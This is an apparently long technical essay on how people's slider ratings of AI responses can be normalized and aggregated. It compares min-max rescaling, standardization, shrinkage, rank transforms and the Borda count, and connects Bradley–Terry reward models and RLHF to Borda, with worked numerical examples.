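Critics have attacked different parts of Hausman's argument. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the claim that the zero-one rule is the only possible one, and offers several other normalizations as proof. These alternatives don't quite refute Hausman, who claims that other rules bring in something besides preference satisfaction. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, accepts the reasoning but attacks the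 underlying theory. Suppose John has the life he would choose above all others and is depressed, while someone else has the life they would choose above all others and is happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off, however either of them feels.

Hausman would agree that this is absurd. He offers the argument largely as a reason to give up the idea that well-being is preference satisfaction, because the only comparison that idea permits is one hardly anyone can accept. An analyst who cites him in support of min-max rescaling would be leaving out his main conclusion.

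Even that half concerns a different scale. Hausman's top and bottom are the best and worst of everything a person has ever conceived of. He explicitly distinguishes this from giving 0 and 1 to the worst and best of the options at hand, which is what min-max rescaling does. Ben's rating of 60 makes A the worst of four responses to one prompt, not the worst he could imagine, and his 70 for D leaves room for something better.

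## Standardization and the idea of equal say

Min-max rescaling sets a participant's weight from only their highest and lowest ratings. Standardization uses all of their ratings, converting each to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the participant's own average. Several philosophers argue that standardization gives everyone an equal say better than any rival method does. Their arguments mainly concern moral theories, and only part of their case carries over to people.

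### Centring and scaling

Standardization centres each participant's ratings by subtracting their mean, then scales them by dividing by their standard deviation. In the running example, the means are 52.5 for Ana, 66.25 for Ben and 46.25 for Chen.

| Totals | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 200 | 198 | 142 | 120 | A |
| Centred only | 35 | 33 | −23 | −45 | A |
| Scaled only | 28.06 | 30.80 | 30.85 | 30.79 | C |
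| Centred and scaled (z-scores) | −2.07 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | C |

Centring subtracts the sum of the three means, 165 points, from every total, so A still leads B by two points. Scaling makes C the winner, with or without centring.

Psychologists who survey people's values often centre without scaling. Schwartz, a leading researcher in the field, justified this by arguing that behaviour depends on how people trade values off against each other, so a survey should measure how important each value is to someone relative to their other values (quoted in Borg and Bardi). Centring affects the comparisons these researchers want to make between people.

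When participants have rated different responses, centring also removes the advantage that generous participants give to whatever they rate. But it penalizes good responses that appeared only alongside other good ones, because some of them must fall below their participant's average. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no reasonable method solves this problem if it normalizes each person's ratings without using anyone else's. Such a method can fail to recover participants' preferences even when they are all the same.

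### Which participants gain

Suppose three new participants rate six responses, P to U. Dina divides them into good and bad. Emil finds one excellent, one terrible and the rest middling. Farah spaces her ratings evenly.

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Emil | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 28.9 |
| Farah | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 34.2 |

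Dina, Emil and Farah all use the whole scale, so min-max divides every rating by 100 and gives the three raters equal weight. Standardization gives Emil 1.73 times as much weight as Dina, and Farah 1.46 times as much.

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina's z-scores | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Emil's z-scores | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Farah's z-scores | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.88 | −1.46 |
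| Total of z-scores | 2.20 | 1.88 | 1.29 | −1.02 | −1.88 | −2.46 |
| Total under min-max | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Q wins under min-max and P wins under standardization. Dina gave P the lowest possible rating, while Emil and Farah both prefer P to Q. Among people whose ratings span the same range, standardization favours those who rate most responses near the middle over those who rate every response at one end or the other.

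Switching from min-max to standardization can change one participant's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most √(n/2), where n is the number of responses. This limit is 1.73 for six responses, which Dina and Emil reach, and 1.41 for four, the number a PRISM participant typically compared. A shift of this size can be enough to change the winner, but it is much smaller than the tenfold change in relative weight from replacing Ana's, Ben's and Chen's raw ratings with min-max ones.

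### Influence as distance

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord make the case for standardization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and would like to multiply each theory's rating of an action by their credence in the theory (how probable they think it is), then add up the results. But moral theories, like people's utilities, share no common unit. MacAskill and his coauthors propose judging normalizations by the *principle of equal say*, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. The principle is vague without a definition of influence, and they offer two.

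One way to measure a person's say is by how far their ratings are from flat, meaning the same for every response. A participant whose ratings are flat has no effect on the choice, whether those ratings are high or low. Multiplying someone's ratings by smaller and smaller numbers brings the ratings closer to flat and shrinks the person's influence. A person's ratings of n responses are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, where the flat sets of ratings form a straight line. If Ana had rated only A and D, she would be at (100, 0), which is 70.7 units from the nearest flat point, (50, 50). Ben would be at (60, 70), only 7.07 units from (65, 65). Under this measure, giving people equal say means stretching or shrinking their ratings until everyone is equally far from the line.

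The result depends on how one measures distance. Let a be the level of the flat set:

- *Euclidean distance*, the ordinary straight-line kind, is the square root of Σ(xⱼ − a)². It is smallest when a is the mean, where it equals the standard deviation times √n. Making it equal for everyone gives standardization. (The paper leaves out the √n, which makes no difference because it is the same for everyone.)
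- *The largest deviation* is the biggest of the gaps |xⱼ − a|. It is smallest when a is halfway between the highest and lowest ratings, where it equals half the range. This gives min-max rescaling.
- *The sum of absolute deviations* is Σ|xⱼ − a|. It is smallest when a is the median, because if more ratings lie above a than below it, raising a shortens more gaps than it lengthens. This gives a rule that divides by the average distance from the median.

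| Distance from flat | Ana | Ben and Chen (each) | Weight of Ben and of Chen, relative to Ana's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | 50 | 5 | 10 | B |
| Euclidean | 83.3 | 7.8 | 10.7 | C |
| Sum of absolute deviations | 162 | 13 | 12.5 | D |

The definition therefore allows three different winners in the running example. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right one, but they defend it as the only one in a family of distances that treats all directions in the space alike. This is a weak reason when the ratings come from people. The axes of the space are actual responses, and it is unclear why a measure of influence should treat a direction that mixes several responses the same as one that represents a single response.

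The argument does count against the alternatives to the zero-one rule that Sen and Sepielli mentioned. Any of these distances gives a set of ratings and its mirror image the same weight, but under Sepielli's scheme, which equalizes the gap between best and mean, Ben would lose 40% of his weight just by reversing his ratings of the four responses to 70, 64, 61 and 60.

### Influence as voting power

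The other definition comes from the study of elections, where a person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the outcome if every way the others might vote is equally likely. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord adapt this by asking what happens when a theory gets a tiny bit of extra credence. For people, the equivalent is a tiny extra weight, p.

The extra weight adds p(xⱼ − xₖ) to the difference between the totals of responses j and k. It reverses their order only if k was ahead by less than that amount. When p is very small, the chance of such a close result is proportional to the gap |xⱼ − xₖ|. The participant's voting power, summed over all pairs of responses, is therefore proportional to their *mean absolute difference*, the average gap between two of their ratings. To equalize voting power in this sense, an analyst divides each person's ratings by that average.

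This version counts a trivial win as much as an important one. To include how much the participant gains, the analyst multiplies the chance of changing the result by the size of the gap, which gives (xⱼ − xₖ)². The average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance, so equalizing it across participants gives standardization. In the running example, Ben and Chen each have 11.0 times Ana's weight under the first version and 10.7 times under the second, and C wins under both.

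MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to count the size of the gain. They point out that, for a utilitarian, getting one's way about a million deaths matters far more than getting it about a pinprick. But people's gains, like their ratings, have no common unit, so the proof measures each gain on the same normalized scale that decides the outcome. Standardization is the only method that passes this test of consistency, but passing it doesn't show that one standard deviation is worth the same to Ana as to Ben.

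The proof also assumes that, before anyone looks at the ratings, every response is equally likely to win. Real sets of responses often include one that nobody would choose. If a participant rates it far below the others, the standard deviation of their ratings goes up, and they lose influence over the choice between the responses that could win.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) reports this problem in a simulated AI agent that used standardization. The agent divided its credence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, and it could divert a runaway trolley from a group of people onto one bystander. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever favour, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases. Doomsday scored −300 under utilitarianism and only −10 under the deontological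 theory, so it raised the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores far more and reduced utilitarianism's weight in the decision.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with the same three philosophers, concludes that min-max has the best formal properties, not standardization. This is partly because duplicating an option can change the standard deviation but never the range.

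### From moral theories to people

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the following example to argue against min-max. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and sorts nearly all actions into permissible and impermissible. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Min-max treats the two theories' ranges as equal, so a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

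The absolutist theory is like Dina, with everything at the two ends of the scale. The utilitarian theory is like Emil, except that its outliers are billions of times further from the everyday options. A slider from 1 to 100 can't produce such a contrast. With four responses, min-max can overweight a rater like Dina by at most 41% compared with standardization, and with a hundred responses by at most a factor of about seven. The example shows that min-max favors raters like Dina, but its absurd result doesn't carry over to ratings of AI responses.

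The principle of equal say has a firmer basis for people than for theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) observe that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, giving it little influence does not wrong it. But a participant whose opinion counts for less because they use the slider cautiously has grounds for complaint.

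### Three purposes of normalization

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three purposes a normalization can serve. It can be a claim of fact, for example that a difference of one standard deviation matters as much to Ana as to Ben. It can be a rule of fairness, which treats people's preferences as equally strong even if they aren't, perhaps to stop a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences from outweighing everyone else. Or it can be a device for compromise between people whose preferences can't be compared. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say is relevant to the facts, but they think it suits the other two purposes.

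The claim that standardization removes response style is factual. It implies that Ana's ratings vary more than Ben's only because she uses the slider differently, and evidence about how strongly each of them feels could disprove it. That evidence wouldn't refute standardization as a fairness rule, which needs a moral defence.

The purpose also matters for the main objection to equal say, that some people have more at stake than others. The zero-one rule faces the same objection. *Moral Uncertainty* replies, for moral theories, that if two theories can't be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so the method ignores no difference in stakes. This is a good defence of a compromise device, but it is much less convincing for people whose stakes plainly differ, such as the daily user of a drug and the mildly curious reader. In such cases, equal say needs the same defences as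 the zero-one rule.

Ignoring stakes can even leave everyone worse off. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that standardization and other methods that avoid comparing theories sometimes recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory involved. The same can happen with people. Suppose three participants compare an old and a new response to each of three prompts. On each prompt, a different participant rates the new response 100 points higher, while the other two rate it 10 points lower. If ratings are standardized separately for each prompt, every gap becomes two standard deviations, whatever its original size, because there are only two responses. The old response therefore wins each time, two to one. Yet by their own ratings, each participant would have gained 80 points overall if the new response had won every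 time. Standardizing each person's ratings once, across all the prompts, can avoid this because large gaps then stay larger than small ones.

Leicht (2023) proposes a version of equal say that allows more for differences in stakes by giving every theory the same sum of ratings across the options but letting the range vary. This method doesn't suit slider ratings, because they have no meaningful zero. Ben's ratings add up to 265 and Chen's to 185, so equalizing the sums would give Chen 43% more weight than Ben, though they have the same opinion and differ only in how generously they rate.

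### Standard-score voting

Standardization has also been proposed for elections. In *Standard-Score Voting System*, an extract from a 1988 book, Merrill describes a rule under which voters rate candidates from 0 to 100, the organizers convert each ballot to z-scores, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The rule is meant to remove the incentive to exaggerate that range voting creates. Merrill calculates how much each of two possible ballots would benefit a voter whose utilities for four candidates are 100, 70, 50 and 0, assuming that every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a close contest.

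| Ballot | Expected benefit, range voting | Expected benefit, standard-score voting |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 100, 70, 50, 0 | 3,533 | 97.1 |
| Exaggerated: 100, 100, 0, 0 | 4,000 | 80.0 |

(Only figures in the same column are comparable.)

Each figure is the average, over every pair of candidates, of the gap between the voter's utilities multiplied by the gap between the scores as counted. Exaggeration helps the voter under range voting because it widens the gaps that matter most to them. Under standard-score voting, which divides the scores by the ballot's standard deviation, exaggeration also raises that deviation from 36.4 to 50, and the voter loses more from the larger divisor than they gain from the wider gaps.

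The same holds for any utilities. In the geometric picture, all standardized ballots lie at the same distance from the flat line, so a voter can choose only the ballot's direction, not its length. The expected benefit is greatest when the ballot points in the same direction as the voter's utilities, so that the gaps between its ratings are proportional to the gaps between the utilities.

This protection depends on voters not knowing which candidates are in contention. Merrill notes that the best ballot may no longer be proportional to the voter's utilities if some close contests are more likely than others. In the running example, Ben can exploit this with the trick that worked under min-max. If he lowers his ratings of B and C to 60, his favourite, D, wins with 1.43 to B's 0.16.

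Merrill recommends the rule only for "a mathematically knowledgeable electorate". But participants who rate AI responses don't have to understand the rule, and they would find it hard to exploit without knowing it or the other ratings.

A moral theory's ratings can't be exaggerated if a computer calculates them, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's simulation. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained a sub-agent for each theory to spend a voting budget strategically. When these sub-agents voted on a dilemma with a compromise option, the agent nearly always chose the option favored by the theory with more credence over the compromise. With standardized ratings, it chose the compromise whenever its credence in the two theories was similar.

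### Flat and nearly flat ratings

Like min-max, standardization divides by zero when a participant rates everything the same. The problem also arises when reward models do the rating. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's candidate responses, standardizes the scores of several reward models for each prompt before combining them, and its formula requires every standard deviation to be above zero. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this problem by adding one millionth to the variance before taking its square root, so identical ratings become zeros and have no effect.

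Nearly flat ratings cause more trouble than completely flat ones because the formula still produces scores for them. If Chen rates D at 51 and everything else at 50, D wins, just as it did under min-max.

Standardization amplifies noise in the ratings of people who see little difference between the responses. Suppose each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Noise then makes up about 2% of the variance in a person's ratings if their real opinions have a standard deviation of 40, half if it is 5, and 96% if it is 1. Standardization gives all three people's ratings a variance of 1, so the third person's ratings count as much as the first's, even though nearly all of their variance is noise.

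The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates toward a more typical value. One simple form sets each participant's weight to

wᵢ = 1 / √(SDᵢ² + c²)

where SDᵢ is the participant's standard deviation and c is a number of slider points that the analyst chooses, ideally by measuring how much people's ratings vary when they rate the same response twice. If c is 5, Chen's one-point gap shrinks from 2.31 to 0.20, and B wins instead of D. Ecoffet and Lehman's correction has the same form, but its c is only a thousandth of a point, far too small to affect noise on a 100-point slider.

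When c is zero, the formula is ordinary standardization, and as c grows, everyone's weight approaches the same value, as in a raw average. With the original ratings in the running example, C wins when c is below about 1, B wins between about 1 and 69, and A wins above that. Shrinkage can also be unfair, because it takes weight away from everyone with a narrow range, including people like Ben, who may have clear opinions and just use the slider cautiously.

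Allouah and colleagues apply shrinkage to each item's collective score instead of to people's weights. Their method finds the score z that minimizes z²/(2L) plus the sum of the distances between z and the participants' scores. The first term ensures that removing one person's ratings changes the score by at most L. Without it, the score would be the median, which a single participant could set to anything if nobody else had rated the item. If L is 1 and everyone who rates an item gives it 10, the item scores 1 with one participant, 3 with three, and 10 only with ten or more. This limits the damage that a careless or malicious participant can do to an item that few people have rated.

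### Standardizing people or countries

Response styles vary between countries as well as between people, and cross-cultural psychologists have tried several ways of correcting for them. In *Standardization in psychological research*, Fischer and Milfont (2010) classify these methods by whose mean and standard deviation they use. Subtracting a mean is supposed to correct for a habit of agreeing with everything, and dividing by a standard deviation for a habit of giving extreme answers. Researchers can apply either correction to each person's ratings separately or to all the ratings from a country together.

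The two levels distribute influence differently. Suppose Ana and Ben live in one country and Chen in another. Standardizing by person gives Ben and Chen equal weight. Standardizing by country divides Ana's and Ben's ratings by 30.4, the standard deviation of all eight of their ratings, and Chen's by 3.9. Chen then has 7.8 times Ben's weight, although they hold the same opinion, because Ben shares a country with Ana, who uses the whole slider. The winner also changes from C to B.

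Country-level standardization gives the pooled ratings of every country the same spread, but it doesn't change inequalities between people in the same country. Ana still has as much advantage over Ben as she had in the raw sum. It also doesn't give countries an equal say in the total, because a country with 300 participants will usually still outweigh one with 30. Giving countries an equal say also requires adjusting for the number of participants.

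The most familiar z-score in psychology compares each person with others on a single question. It would be useless for choosing a response because it subtracts each response's average rating, so if everyone has rated every response, they all end up with an average score of zero.

Standardizing by person removes all differences in level, including real ones, so a participant who finds every response poor becomes indistinguishable from one who finds them all excellent. Fischer and Milfont compare this to standardizing the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant and concluding that the mouse has the longer tail. The procedure can also distort relationships in the data. When Fischer and Milfont standardized 150 students' answers to a personality questionnaire person by person, only two of its five dimensions still matched those in the raw answers by the usual criterion. This matters to a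 developer who wants to use standardized ratings to find groups of like-minded participants. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* similarly warns that the procedure can exaggerate differences between countries.

That article recommends using pairs of opposite questions instead. Someone who agrees both that they are outgoing and that they are shy is probably agreeing out of habit. Fischer and Milfont likewise advise researchers to estimate response styles directly where they can. The true level of an attitude is unknown, so a blanket correction may remove real differences along with the bias. For AI ratings, this would mean measuring how each participant uses the slider, for example by having everyone rate a few responses whose quality is not in dispute.

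## Rank transforms, pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

An analyst who uses a rank transform doesn't have to estimate how each person uses the slider, because a habit that shifts, stretches or bends the scale doesn't change the order of the ratings. Rank-based rules are also much more common in AI development than their name suggests, because training a reward model on pairwise comparisons produces nearly the same rule without any rescaling.

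### The same numbers for everyone

Suppose the analyst scores each participant's lowest-rated response 0, the next 1, and so on. Ana, Ben and Chen then all have the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, in different orders. Each has a range of 3, a standard deviation of 1.12 and an average gap of 1.67 between two responses. The analyst no longer has to choose between equalizing the range, equalizing the standard deviation, and Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives, because ranking equalizes all of these quantities.

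The drawback of the rank transform is that participants can no longer decide how to distribute their influence across the options. Ben's one-point gap between C and D counts as much as Ana's 62-point gap between B and C, so the transform in effect multiplies his gap by 1 and hers by 1/62. It multiplies Ben's six-point gap between A and B by 1/6, so the multiplier varies even within one person's ratings.

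This is why D wins the running example under ranks and B wins under min-max. B is the only response that all three participants place more than halfway up their own scale, but ranks record only that it is Ana's second choice and the other two participants' third.

Ranks remove the incentive to exaggerate, since Ben gains nothing by stretching the gaps between his scores, but participants can still gain by misreporting their order. If Ana moves C to the top of her ranking, C gets 7 points and beats D, which has 6. Ana gains because she prefers C to D, but she has to rank C above her real favourite, A. Range voters never need to put another option above their favourite for strategic reasons.

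### Ties

When a participant gives several responses the same rating, each usually gets the average of the ranks they occupy. Dina sorts six responses into three good and three bad, so each good one gets 4 points (the average of 3, 4 and 5) and each bad one gets 1.

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Emil | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
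| Farah | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Total | 11 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | |

P wins, as it did under standardization. The three participants' ranks no longer have the same spread, because a tie among t responses lowers the sum of squared deviations by (t³ − t)/12. Without ties, that sum is 17.5 for six responses. Dina's two three-way ties lower it by 4, and Emil's four-way tie lowers it by 5.

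People who report indifference therefore get less influence. This seems more defensible than giving less influence to people whose ratings span a narrow range, since a tie is better evidence of indifference than a small gap. But someone who uses only three or four positions on the slider will also produce ties. An analyst could restore equal spread by standardizing the ranks or by breaking ties at random, though random tie-breaking would add noise.

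Completely flat ratings cause no trouble here. If Chen rates everything 50, every response gets 1.5 points, and Chen has no effect on the order. Nearly flat ratings are still a problem. If Chen raises D to 51, D gets 3 points and the other three responses get 1 each, which is about three-quarters of the usual spread.

### Summing ranks

The sum of these ranks is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. A response's rank from the bottom, starting at 0, is the number of responses below it. When tied responses are given their average rank, each gets half a point for every other response it is tied with.

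The Borda total can also be read as a win rate. Each participant's ranking of four responses compares D with the three others, so three participants give nine comparisons involving D. D wins six of them, or 67%. C wins 56% of its comparisons, B 44% and A 33%. The Borda winner is the response with the highest win rate, averaged over participants and opponents.

That response need not be the one a majority prefers. Suppose three people rank X first, Y second and Z last, and two others rank Y first, Z second and X last. X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head contest. But Y gets 7 Borda points and X gets 6, because the two people who prefer Y rank it two places above X, while the other three rank X only one place above Y. Adding a near-copy of Z, ranked next to Z by everyone, would widen the gap. *Open Problems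 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which surveys voting rules as trainable systems, lists the failure to choose Condorcet winners among the faults that RLHF inherits from Borda.

### Why a reward model follows the Borda order

Most preference datasets consist of pairwise comparisons, in which a participant picks the better of two responses. Developers who start from ratings or rankings often convert them, recording a win for the higher-placed response in every pair. They then usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each response y a reward r(y). It assumes that y beats z with probability

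σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem that connects this model to Borda. Fix a prompt and a pool from which the developer draws responses to compare. Let Borda(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers y to a response drawn at random from the pool. If the rewards are the best possible fit, then

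Borda(y) > Borda(z) exactly when r(y) > r(z)

The proof takes two steps. Raising r(y) raises the model's predicted win rate for y, and the fit is best when that prediction equals the actual win rate:

Borda(y) = average over z in the pool of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every response because all responses are compared against the same pool. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

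In the running example, Ben and Chen outvote Ana on every pair, so D's observed win rate is 67% against each of A, B and C. The fitted rewards are about −0.53 for A, −0.17 for B, 0.17 for C and 0.53 for D, which matches the Borda order. With these rewards, D's predicted win rate is 74% against A, 67% against B and 59% against C. The predictions for A and C are wrong, but the average of all three equals the observed rate.

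Ernst Zermelo published the equation used in the proof in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The factor by which DPO raises or lowers each response's probability also follows the Borda order.

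The usual training pipeline includes a normalization choice even when nobody rescales a rating, because each comparison counts as one win, however strongly the participant felt.

The theorem describes an idealized case. It assumes that the developer knows what share of the population prefers each response in every pair, and that the best-fitting rewards are finite. (If Ana were absent, D would win every comparison and its reward would grow without limit.) It also assumes that each response's reward can be set to any value independently of the others. A real reward model is one network with shared parameters, so changing the reward of one response changes the rewards of others. Real data also cover only a few of the possible pairs.

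The shared parameters can seriously distort the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every participant prefers the second. This can happen because the fit favors features that matter in most comparisons, while a unanimous preference may depend on a feature that rarely matters. The Borda count always ranks a unanimously preferred response higher. "Approximately Borda" is a fair description of the rule that the training objective favors, but a particular reward model may not follow it.

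Some developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. The model then approximates the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the running example, Ana's votes would then have no effect, since she is in the minority on all six pairs. With individual votes, her choices at least narrow the gaps between the rewards.

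### Weight from the number of pairs

Converting ratings into pairs can also give more weight to participants who rate more responses. Someone who rates k responses produces k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two responses, 6 for four and 36 for nine. If every pair counts equally, a participant who rated nine responses has six times the weight of one who rated four.

Discarding ties has a similar effect. Farah's six ratings produce 15 pairs, but Dina's and Emil's produce only 9 each, because the other 6 are ties. Halpern and colleagues' version of the Borda score counts a tie as half a win for each side, which keeps those pairs in the data.

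*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard remedy. Participants ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. The team instead processed all of a prompt's pairs together and divided their combined loss by the number of pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss.

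This correction gives equal weight to every ranking but not to every person, so a participant who ranks responses to ten prompts still counts ten times as much as one who ranks responses to a single prompt. It also gives different weights to people's judgments of the same pair. Suppose one person ranks nine responses to a prompt and another ranks only two of them. The first person's comparison of those two responses now has a weight of 1/36, while the second person's has a weight of 1. A developer has to choose between equal weight per pair, per ranking and per person, and these agree only if all rankings are the same length and everyone completes the same number of them.

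Pair counts affect the fit in another way when opinions don't match any Bradley–Terry model, as in the running example. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If half the comparisons were between D and C, the model would predict that pair more accurately and the others less accurately. People who happened to judge common pairs would have more influence on the model's errors.

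### What discarding strength costs

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the cost with three equally large groups who judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium length has the lowest average but the highest Borda score, so DPO would favor a length that no group strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

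Normalizations other than ranking have the same problem. Min-max rescaling gives the medium length a total of 1.5 and the other two 1 each, and standardization also puts it first. The example therefore illustrates the general objection that equal say ignores what people have at stake.

*Distributional Preference Learning* identifies a problem more specific to ranks. The Borda count in effect replaces a person's utility for a response with its percentile, the share of other responses that the person likes less. If most responses are about average, the same difference in utility changes the percentile a lot near the middle and hardly at all at the extremes, so Borda gives too little weight to very good and very bad responses. In the paper's example, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives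 their strong preference too little weight.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate bounds on how large the loss can get in the worst case over all possible populations. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had.

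The result depends on how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that someone whose utilities for two responses differ by d picks the better one with probability σ(βd). The parameter β is the same for everyone.

| β | Picks the better response when d = 0.1 | Picks it when d = 1 | Lowest guarantee any rule can give | Upper bound for Borda |
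|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is low, people make many mistakes, especially when they care less about the difference between two responses, so the share of votes a response gets partly reflects how strongly people prefer it. That information disappears when β is high, because people reliably pick the response they prefer whether the difference is large or small. Consistent participants, whom developers usually want, therefore make it harder to find the response with the highest average utility.

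The figures in the fourth column are (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and the Borda figures are the square of this. The lower limit applies when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses. Borda's true worst case lies between the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β.

The proof of the lower limit uses a population whose votes carry no information. For β = 5, let 2.5% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 97.5% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for a, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. Every pairwise vote therefore splits 50–50, so no rule can distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other.

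This benchmark compares strength of preference between people, treating the minority's preference as a hundred times stronger than the majority's. If the analyst first rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, *a* would still average 0.025, but every other response would average 0.975, and *a* would become the worst choice. Gölz and colleagues note that assuming utilities lie between 0 and 1 is weaker than requiring each person's to span the whole range or add up to 1. It still assumes a common scale, so distortion can't show that ranks are worse than min-max unless we already accept that the raw differences are real. The shared β has a similar effect, because it makes a careless participant look like one with mild preferences.

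Converting slider ratings into pairs discards even the information in people's mistakes. Ben's 70 always beats his 69, as if β were infinite, and the only noise left is whatever the ratings already contained. The older theory of distortion assumes that people always vote for what they prefer, and under that assumption Borda's worst-case distortion is unbounded.

Training can make the loss larger. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that restriction the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. The proof uses a response that appears in most comparisons but that the original model almost never produces. The reward model fits this response well and makes mistakes about the responses the language model will choose between. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because it uses no rewards and instead searches for a policy that no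 other permitted policy beats in head-to-head votes. Its worst case matches the lower limit in the table.

Distortion may be much lower in ordinary populations than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to estimate how satisfied each group would have been. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that can serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08. These figures treat the ratings as utilities, so they include whatever response styles the coffee drinkers had.

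### Can badly calibrated ratings beat rankings?

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* proves that, for at least one kind of problem, ratings contain trustworthy information beyond their order even when people distort the scale in unknown ways. This contradicts a common argument for ranks, which is that only the order of such ratings can be trusted.

In the simplest version, there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer rates one item, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scores rise with an item's true quality but can otherwise distort it in any way. Rankings are useless here because nobody has compared the two items. Picking the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than a coin toss either, and no other fixed rule is. Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher-scoring item with probability

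(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and the gap is the difference between the two scores. (Other increasing functions for w also work.)

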